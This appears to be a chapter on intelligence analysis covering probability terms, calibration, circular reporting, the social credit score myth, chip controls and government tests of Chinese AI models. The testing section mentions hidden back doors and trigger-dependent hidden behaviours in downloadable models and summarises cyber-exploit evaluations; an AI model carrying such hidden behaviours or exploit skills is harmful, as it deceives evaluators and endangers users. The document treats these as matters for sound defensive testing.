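Analysts often describe likelihood in words when a number would be clearer, and readers interpret the words differently. American and British intelligence agencies have therefore assigned fixed probability ranges to a short list of terms. The American ranges are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for written analysis. The British ranges are in the "probability yardstick" of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the official who sets standards for British analysts.

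| American term | Probability | British term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

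The British and American scales nearly match, but their terms can mislead. A British "realistic possibility" is always below even odds, which most readers would not guess. The British scale also has gaps, such as at 22 percent, which no term covers. In the worked example, the city's claim was "unlikely" on both scales before analysts considered the logs. Afterwards it was "highly likely" on the British scale and on the border between "likely" and "very likely" on the American one, which is a good reason to print the number as well.

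Words outside the list have no set probability. LatestLY's headline that Geedge's system "could predict" critics would be true whether the probability was 2 percent or 90 percent.

Directive 203 also separates likelihood from confidence, and tells analysts not to put both in one sentence. Likelihood is the chance that the claim is true. Confidence describes how good the evidence is, and so how far the estimate might move when more arrives. A 50 percent estimate for a coin toss deserves high confidence because no further document will change it. The 80 percent estimate for the city deserves low or moderate confidence because it depends on one leak.

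### Keeping score

An analyst is calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the claims they give an 80 percent chance turn out to be true. Judging this takes a record of many estimates, because claims given an 80 percent chance should still be false about one time in five.

The usual measure is the Brier score. For each claim, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the claim was true or 0 if it was false, and square the result. The score is the average over all the claims, so lower is better. Suppose an analyst gave 0.80 to a claim that proved true, and 0.29 and 0.60 to two that proved false:

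(0.80 − 1)² = 0.04

(0.29 − 0)² = 0.08

(0.60 − 0)² = 0.36

The average Brier score is 0.16. Someone who answered 0.50 every time would score 0.25, and a perfect forecaster would score 0. Exaggerating also worsens the expected score. An analyst who believes a claim has an 80 percent chance of being true can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so, but 0.20 by claiming certainty.

In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what later happened. The forecasts were well calibrated, and the analysts also discriminated well, meaning they gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

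The analysts' main error was underconfidence. Events they called probable happened more often than they had estimated, especially on harder and more policy-relevant questions. They usually leaned clearly one way, with few forecasts between 40 and 60 percent. Mandel and Barnes could remove much of the error by mechanically shifting the probabilities towards 0 or 1.

Applying the same correction to estimates of police surveillance would be a mistake. The Canadian forecasts were about events that became known, so the analysts could learn from the results. Whether a Chinese city matches faces live may stay secret for decades, and an analyst who gets no feedback may well be overconfident instead. One remedy is to add small forecasts whose outcomes will become known. An analyst who believes the city's system is running could predict that the police will sign a maintenance contract within a year,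 or that their next tender will not ask for a way to link the cameras. Three or four such forecasts per city would soon produce a record that someone could score.

### Testing a rival's AI directly

Analysts can run some AI systems themselves and skip most of this inference. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the agency that tests face recognition. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center's new name and describes its mandate to assess the capabilities of "adversary" systems and look for hidden back doors in them. The name change follows the US government's decision to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

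In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi had beaten the best American models in a coding comparison by the evaluator Arena and ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking. Six days later, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published results on the narrower question of how well Kimi could carry out cyberattacks.

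*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one, the models were asked to write attacks on 41 recent security holes in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and the testers recorded how far each attack got. The most serious outcome lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step path to the goal, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

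| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, another Chinese model | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the 41 security holes | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Attacks that could run any code | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable American models had managed six and seven.

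A direct test can be far stronger evidence than any document. If Kimi had been as good as the leading models, which succeeded about half the time, it would have failed all 41 tasks less than once in a hundred billion tries, assuming the tasks were independent. They weren't quite independent, since all 41 concerned the same software. The testers might also have set Kimi up badly, which limits the likelihood ratio much as the risk of forgery does for leaked logs. UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary, and could run only a selection of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Still, the results are very strong evidence that Kimi was behind at cyberattacks in July. They don't refute the Arena rankings, which measured other skills. Neither test can settle the claim that "China erased America's lead" because it is too vague.

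CAISI has done more thorough work on GLM-5.2. The Chinese company Z.ai released this model on 16 June 2026 along with its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run a copy. CAISI (2026) found that its overall abilities resembled those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and that on cyber tasks it matched a model released only four months before it. UK AISI estimated that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. The two government testers therefore agree fairly well, but they work together too closely to count as fully independent.

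These results age quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and CAISI has since published an item on it, according to NIST. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test on 30 October. It found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing code to exploit security holes, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). An estimate made in July with no review date would have misled readers by autumn.

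In a report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Even a model that anyone can download may have hidden behaviours, which testers will not see if they never ask the questions that trigger them. But testers who have the weights can run the model thousands of times, change the questions, examine its internals and give the same copy to a sceptical colleague.

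Software is only one part of a police surveillance system, and analysts can't download and test the rest, which the police control. Testing a model that a supplier builds into such a system shows roughly how well the software could describe a street scene under good conditions, but not whether anyone has connected the cameras.

The New York Times came about as close to testing a police surveillance system as outsiders usually can. Its reporters took public video from Bryant Park in Manhattan, collected public photos of people who worked nearby, and ran both through Amazon's commercial face recognition software. The software detected 2,750 faces in nine hours of footage, and one frame matched the portrait of a college professor with a similarity score of 89 percent. The test cost about $60. It was good evidence that almost anyone could build a face recognition system. But the reporters would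 have needed the New York police's own watchlist and a log of the alerts to find out what the police could do with the 9,000 camera feeds they had access to in lower Manhattan.

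## How do inflated claims distort threat assessment?

Lawmakers seldom see the contract or leaked log behind a claim about a rival's technology. Several people have usually repeated the claim before it reaches them, each leaving out a doubt or adding a detail, and some of those people benefit if others believe it.

### How one source comes to look like many

In circular reporting, several sources repeat a single claim, so it looks independently confirmed. This can happen without anyone lying. For example, Chinese state media publish a boast, a foreign newspaper quotes it, a think tank cites the newspaper, and a lawmaker cites the think tank. A journalist may then report the lawmaker's alarm as news.

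Repeating a claim adds no evidence for it, but an analyst who counts each repetition as independent evidence can badly overestimate a threat. Suppose one newspaper report justifies raising the estimated probability that a claim is true from 10 to 25 percent. If a think tank paper and a speech repeat that report, and the analyst treats them as two more reports of equal weight, the estimate rises to 75 percent.

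Reports can also present plans as deployments. Chinese planners set goals for a particular year, and headline writers can easily leave out the word "planned". ChinaFile complained in 2020 that writing about Sharp Eyes "too often mistakes official rhetoric for results". Vincent Brussee, an analyst at MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, offers a way to guess which plans will stall. In *China’s digital paradox*, he argues that officials adopt technology quickly when they see a threat to the regime, and slowly when a project has to track many things or involves many regions and departments. By that test, a police platform in Xinjiang should be in use long before a national system for rating honesty.

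Analysts also have good reasons to prefer a false alarm to a missed threat. If a false alarm costs F and a missed threat costs M, it makes sense to warn whenever the probability of the threat is above this threshold:

F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a threat is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the analyst should warn once the probability of the threat reaches 10 percent. This causes problems when readers take the warning to mean that the threat is likely. Analysts also have an incentive to warn, since an inquiry may follow a surprise attack, but few people investigate an overrated enemy who never attacked.

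Other people gain when an adversary looks strong, and they can make it look strong just by choosing which of its claims to repeat. An agency can then ask for a bigger budget, a Western company can sell a product to close the gap, and a campaigner can point to the foreign example as a warning.

### The missile gap and Iraq

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, many American officials feared that it would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles and a long lead over the United States. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The high estimates rested largely on what Soviet factories could build, since nobody had seen the missiles. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, was among the most alarmed. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

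In September 1961, American intelligence agencies estimated from satellite photographs that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 missile launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, so Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missile strength probably helped leave his country further behind.

Saddam Hussein got rid of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s but obstructed inspectors for years, partly because he wanted Iran to think he might still have some. Western agencies treated the obstruction as strong evidence of hidden weapons. But he had a reason to obstruct inspectors whether or not he had weapons, so the obstruction was much weaker evidence than it looked. Circular reporting added to the error. The claim that Iraq had mobile germ weapon laboratories came largely from one defector in Germany, but by February 2003 it was part of the American case to the UN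 Security Council. Two months earlier, Iraq had truthfully told the UN that it had no banned weapons, but few governments that had watched years of evasion believed it.

### One score for every citizen

China's social credit system is a useful modern case because officials published the rules. The State Council's *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014) listed many problems the cabinet wanted to fix, including counterfeit goods, tax evasion, unsafe food and academic misconduct. It told officials to keep records of who broke the rules, share the records between departments, and reward the honest and punish the dishonest. Civil servants were to have "sincerity dossiers" too. The laws, standards and shared records were to be in place by 2020.

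*Untrustworthy*, by Jeremy Daum, a Yale Law School researcher who translates Chinese regulations, divides China's social credit system into financial credit reports like those in other countries, blacklists that regulators use to enforce existing laws, and campaigns to teach honesty. Under the blacklists, a company that sells tainted food may later have trouble getting a licence to trade securities. Daum wrote in 2019 that neither the 2014 plan nor any other high-level rule mentioned a social credit score.

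The idea of a score seems to have come from news coverage. On the day the government released the plan, China Daily (2014) reported that individuals would be "coded based on identity card numbers" so that departments could share records. Such a code only helps an official find the right file. But by May 2015, *China announces it is scoring its citizens using big data* (2015), a MetaFilter post, was quoting an article in which each of 1.3 billion citizens gets both "a score for his or her behavior" and a "credit code".

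In October 2015 Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) brought the story to a larger audience. Stanley (2015), in *China’s Nightmarish Citizen Scores Are a Warning For Americans*, wrote that everybody had a score between 350 and 950, and that political posts by a person or their friends lowered it. He relied mainly on one article and included a brief caution about its accuracy. Three days later he added that readers were questioning the article, and that he wished he had put the caution more strongly. The Week's *China's tyrannical new 'credit score' is a warning to America* and the Washington Examiner's *China’s Terrifying New Technology for Controlling Citizens and How Yahoo Enabled It* both repeated the story and credited the ACLU, so a reader who saw all three pieces had seen only one source.

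Stanley was open about why the story appealed to him. He hoped the Chinese system would become "household knowledge" and show Americans what to avoid, as the Soviet Union once had. Critics had called the ACLU's warnings theoretical, and China seemed to be doing everything the ACLU had warned about. Stanley acted in good faith, but a campaigner who needs such an example is badly placed to check whether it is accurate.

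The story then reached politicians and scholars. In his speech *On the Administration’s Policy toward China*, US Vice President Pence (2018) called the credit system "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". *Constructing a Data-Driven Society* (Liang, Das and colleagues, 2020) described it as "on track for full deployment on 1.4 billion citizens by 2020". The article about the 626 million cameras, *The New York Times Built a Functioning Private Facial Recognition System*, linked the cameras to the credit system and said face recognition would help the government award and deduct points.

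In *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, written just after Pence's speech, Horsley traced several of the mistakes. The table combines that account with Daum's and Brussee's.

| What people believed | What existed | Probable source of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Every citizen has a score | ID numbers that let agencies find a person's records | "Coded" in the 2014 news report, and a Chinese term for credit reporting often translated as "credit scoring" |
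| Buying video games lowers it | Sesame Credit, a private scheme that customers could join, looked at shopping | Confusion of a company's programme with the government's |
| People with low scores can't fly | Courts barred people on a blacklist for defying judgments | Confusion of the blacklist with local points schemes |
| Criticising the government costs points | The city of Suining reportedly deducted points for petitions and online comments | Confusion of a local trial with a national rule |
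| It covers everyone from 2020 | 2020 was the deadline for laws, standards and shared records | Confusion of a plan with a deployment |

Details also varied between accounts. In Stanley's account, 950 was the best possible score. Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, quotes a European claim that anyone whose score drops to 950 "will be subject to re-education". The two claims may describe different schemes, but people who had checked would not have repeated both.

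### Corrections can overshoot too

Daum was correcting the story by 2018. He explained in China Law & Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (2018) that there was no score, and The China Project's *Social credit system* (2018) quotes his view that the system was "pretty mundane regulatory law".

The critics were right about the national score, but Brussee found that in late 2016 the State Council did propose to "explore" a system for managing personal integrity scores. This seems to conflict with Daum's statement that no high-level rule mentioned a score, unless one treats integrity scores as separate, as Daum does. A few dozen places ran trials. Besides Suining, Rongcheng marked people down for littering and jaywalking, and Suzhou planned penalties for cheating in online games. Chinese official media criticised many of the trials, partly because they restricted people's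 legal rights. In 2019 the central government ruled that scores could not be used to penalise citizens, and in 2021 Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary, with rewards only. Someone who wrote in 2017 that China might give everyone a score was describing a real possibility, which the government later rejected.

"Mundane" is also too mild a word for the blacklist. Maya Wang (2017), in *China's Chilling 'Social Credit' Blacklist*, described the journalist Liu Hu, who lost a defamation case and paid the court to publish an apology. Months later, he found he could not buy a plane ticket. *The New York Times Built a Functioning Private Facial Recognition System* cites Time magazine's figure of 17 million people barred from flights. That number could be accurate even though the article wrongly attributes the bans to low scores.

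The correction that China has no national social rating score may also go out of date. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) reports on a study by Lin Jianxing, a law student at Sichuan University. Lin still describes behaviour ratings in only a limited number of cities, but warns that AI could turn them into a tool for monitoring people's behaviour. A 2025 government plan calls for AI in public services, so the correction needs a review date.

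### The European ban on social scoring

The European Union's AI Act bans social scoring, and its sponsors almost certainly had China in mind, though Daum and Horsley had published their corrections years before. Genicot's *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* quotes Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, who in 2023 gave social scoring as an example of harmful AI and said that "China uses it to control individuals". Dragoș Tudorache, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the law, spoke of social scoring "like what happens in China", according to NewsBusters, a conservative American site.

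The myth's effect on the law is harder to judge. Europeans distrusted scores long before 2014. Genicot describes a French health ministry system from 1970 that used facts such as the parents' occupation to pick out children "at risk". Poorer families were more likely to get the label, and the outcry helped produce a 1978 law against decisions based only on automated profiles. The EU's data protection law has a similar rule. Europe would therefore probably have restricted AI scoring without the story about China, though perhaps not with an outright ban under that name.

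The first draft does seem to have been written with China in mind, since it covered only scoring by public authorities. Europe's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to cover private companies as well, and the final law does. But it still allows most everyday scoring. Banks may score borrowers, insurers may score risks and agencies may look for fraud, if the purpose is clear and the treatment is justified, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

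In MIT Technology Review's *The AI myth Western lawmakers get wrong*, Brussee says the EU was "essentially banning thin air" when it banned social scoring. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* reports a similar complaint, that the ban targets something that doesn't exist, and the opposite complaint, that it is too narrow. Genicot thinks the wording is loose enough for courts to use against unfair scoring in Europe. If they do, a mistaken belief about China will have unintentionally given Europeans a useful right.

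Genicot's article also shows how hard these stories are to remove. Genicot points out that the reality in China is "more nuanced", but the article's summary still describes a 2014 project "aiming to rate every Chinese citizen". According to a footnote, Genicot showed a draft to the Commission officials writing guidelines on the ban, and they copied some of its statements. A lawyer who cites both the guidelines and the article for the same reading may therefore be relying on Genicot twice.

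### Did chip controls slow Geedge?

Confusion about social credit is easy to see years later. The more recent and more careful claim that American chip controls slowed the surveillance company Geedge is harder to judge. Benson and Goldstein base it on the leaked papers in which researchers complained of "GPU limitations" in 2024 and then turned to knowledge graphs.

Benson and Goldstein conclude that US chip controls were "quietly suffocating Beijing's surveillance ambitions". The United States banned sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with slower versions, including the A800s that Geedge owned, and in October 2023 Washington banned those too. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were meanwhile buying all the computing power they could get, and smaller firms had to rent chips or scale back. Geedge changed its method soon after, and they write that its progress "appears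 to have slowed".

The documents directly support only the first step of this argument, that the team felt short of chips. The argument also requires that the controls caused the shortage, that the shortage caused the change of method, and that the change slowed the work. If each has a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 34 percent. The inference from one company to Beijing's overall ambitions is weaker still.

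Each link has a plausible rival explanation:

- Almost every AI team wants more chips than it has, and a small company may simply have lacked the money.
- In 2024 many teams with plenty of chips were also connecting language models to knowledge graphs, because this reduces invented answers.
- Geedge had been building software to map people's relationships since 2022, so a graph of who knows whom may have continued earlier work.
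- The A800 was slower than the banned A100 mainly at passing data to other chips. That matters a great deal for training a huge model, but much less for adapting a small one on a single machine.
- Benson and Goldstein don't measure how fast the project was moving before the shortage, so it is hard to tell whether it slowed.

Beijing's behaviour fits poorly with the idea that a chip shortage is suffocating its security services. When Washington allowed some sales of the more advanced H200 chip, Chinese firms placed large orders, but their government blocked them. One might expect a government whose security services were desperate for chips to let the orders through.

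Benson and Goldstein have good replies. The researchers were writing for colleagues and had no reason to flatter American policy, so their complaint is better evidence than any public statement. The controls and the domestic boom both strained the same limited supply of chips, and Nvidia would surely have sold more without the controls. A team with enough chips could have built both the graphs and the larger models. Benson and Goldstein say Beijing blocked the orders to help its own chipmakers and gain leverage over the best Western chips. They also claim only that the controls delayed the project, which is easier to defend than the claim that they stopped it.

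Someone with the files could test this. If the team was already planning knowledge graphs before October 2023, the chips probably didn't cause the change. Rejected purchase requests would help show whether the obstacle was the price or the ban. It would also help to know whether a similar Chinese laboratory with plenty of chips made the same switch.

Until someone does that, it is reasonable to think, with low confidence, that the controls contributed, but the evidence is too thin to be a main argument for tighter controls. The threat the paper describes also suits its recommendation, since it is serious enough to need controls and weak enough for controls to work. That is a reason to ask for more evidence, though it doesn't make the paper wrong.

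### When the doubters were wrong

In 2017 and early 2018, reports of mass detention in Xinjiang came mostly from relatives abroad, Radio Free Asia, and a few researchers who read tenders and satellite images. One early estimate of about a million detainees was extrapolated from interviews about a handful of villages. Doubters pointed out that the sample was tiny, the American government funded Radio Free Asia, and nobody could visit freely. In August 2018, Chinese officials told a UN committee that there were no re-education camps.

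Two months later, the Xinjiang authorities changed their regulations to authorise "vocational training" centres. Files leaked later recorded more than 15,000 people being sent to such centres in one week.

The doubters had a fair criticism of the number, but they treated it as a reason to doubt that the camps existed. The two claims needed separate probabilities. The relatives' accounts also deserved more weight than they got, because people who spoke out put their families in danger. The official denial deserved very little weight, since the government would have made it whether or not the camps existed.

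A different mistake is to assume that a censor has to stop everyone. If getting around a filter is slow, unreliable or frightening, most people will read what is easy to reach. This mistake lay behind the common belief around 2000 that nobody could censor the internet. In March 2000, President Bill Clinton said that China's attempt to control it was like "trying to nail Jell-O to the wall". Engineers had good reasons to agree, since users can get around almost any filter. But the Great Firewall worked well enough that Geedge, whose founder designed it, has sold related equipment to four foreign governments.

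Advocates can gain as easily from making an adversary look weak as from making it look strong. Clinton was also promoting a policy. He was asking Congress to approve a trade deal with China, and the deal looked more attractive if the internet would open the country by itself.

Debunking can also mislead, because failures such as the Zhengzhou glasses make good stories that people remember after the technology has improved. NIST measured gains between 2015 and 2024, so a reader who learned in 2018 that Chinese face recognition was mostly theatre would now be badly misinformed. Brussee saw this danger and added to his article on the mythical score that China's surveillance apparatus was real.

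### What each error costs

People who believe inflated claims direct money and attention to the wrong threats. Brussee complains that the imaginary social credit score drew interest away from Sharp Eyes, which was more invasive and was actually being built. Daum adds that if China stands for the worst that technology can do, anything milder looks acceptable. Europeans and Americans may then tolerate scoring by their own governments and companies because it is not as bad as a Chinese system that doesn't exist.

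Foreigners who repeat a regime's boasts also help it deter people by spreading the panopticon bluff that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe. A resident of Beijing may discount a claim in *People's Daily* but will find it harder to dismiss in a foreign newspaper or a human rights group's report, because those sources seem to have no reason to flatter the police. Alarmed coverage abroad may also help vendors, because an official in another country who wants to control protesters could read an article about an all-seeing Chinese platform as a recommendation.

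Dismissing a real capability does equally serious harm, often to people with less protection. A petitioner who thinks the police can't combine train and phone records will buy a ticket in his own name. A journalist who thinks the same may lead officers to a source. In Xinjiang, each month of doubt gave governments a reason to wait and foreign companies a reason to keep selling. Engineers who think a censor is incompetent may not build tools to get around it until it has improved.

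Publicising the systems' failures, as Anastasopoulos and Lian advise, could reduce fear, since research they cite shows that people are less willing to defer to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But people who conclude from a failed prediction that the police can't recognise a face could get arrested, and the police also learn what to fix. Publishing a failure is therefore safer if the report states when and where it happened and which function failed.

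The same probability can justify different actions. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that police at a station match phones to faces. Someone travelling to a banned protest should leave their phone at home, because doing so is easy and being identified could lead to detention. A newspaper should not report the matching as fact. A parliament could reasonably ban exports to the station's supplier if the ban would do little harm, but it should want better evidence before spending billions to match the capability.
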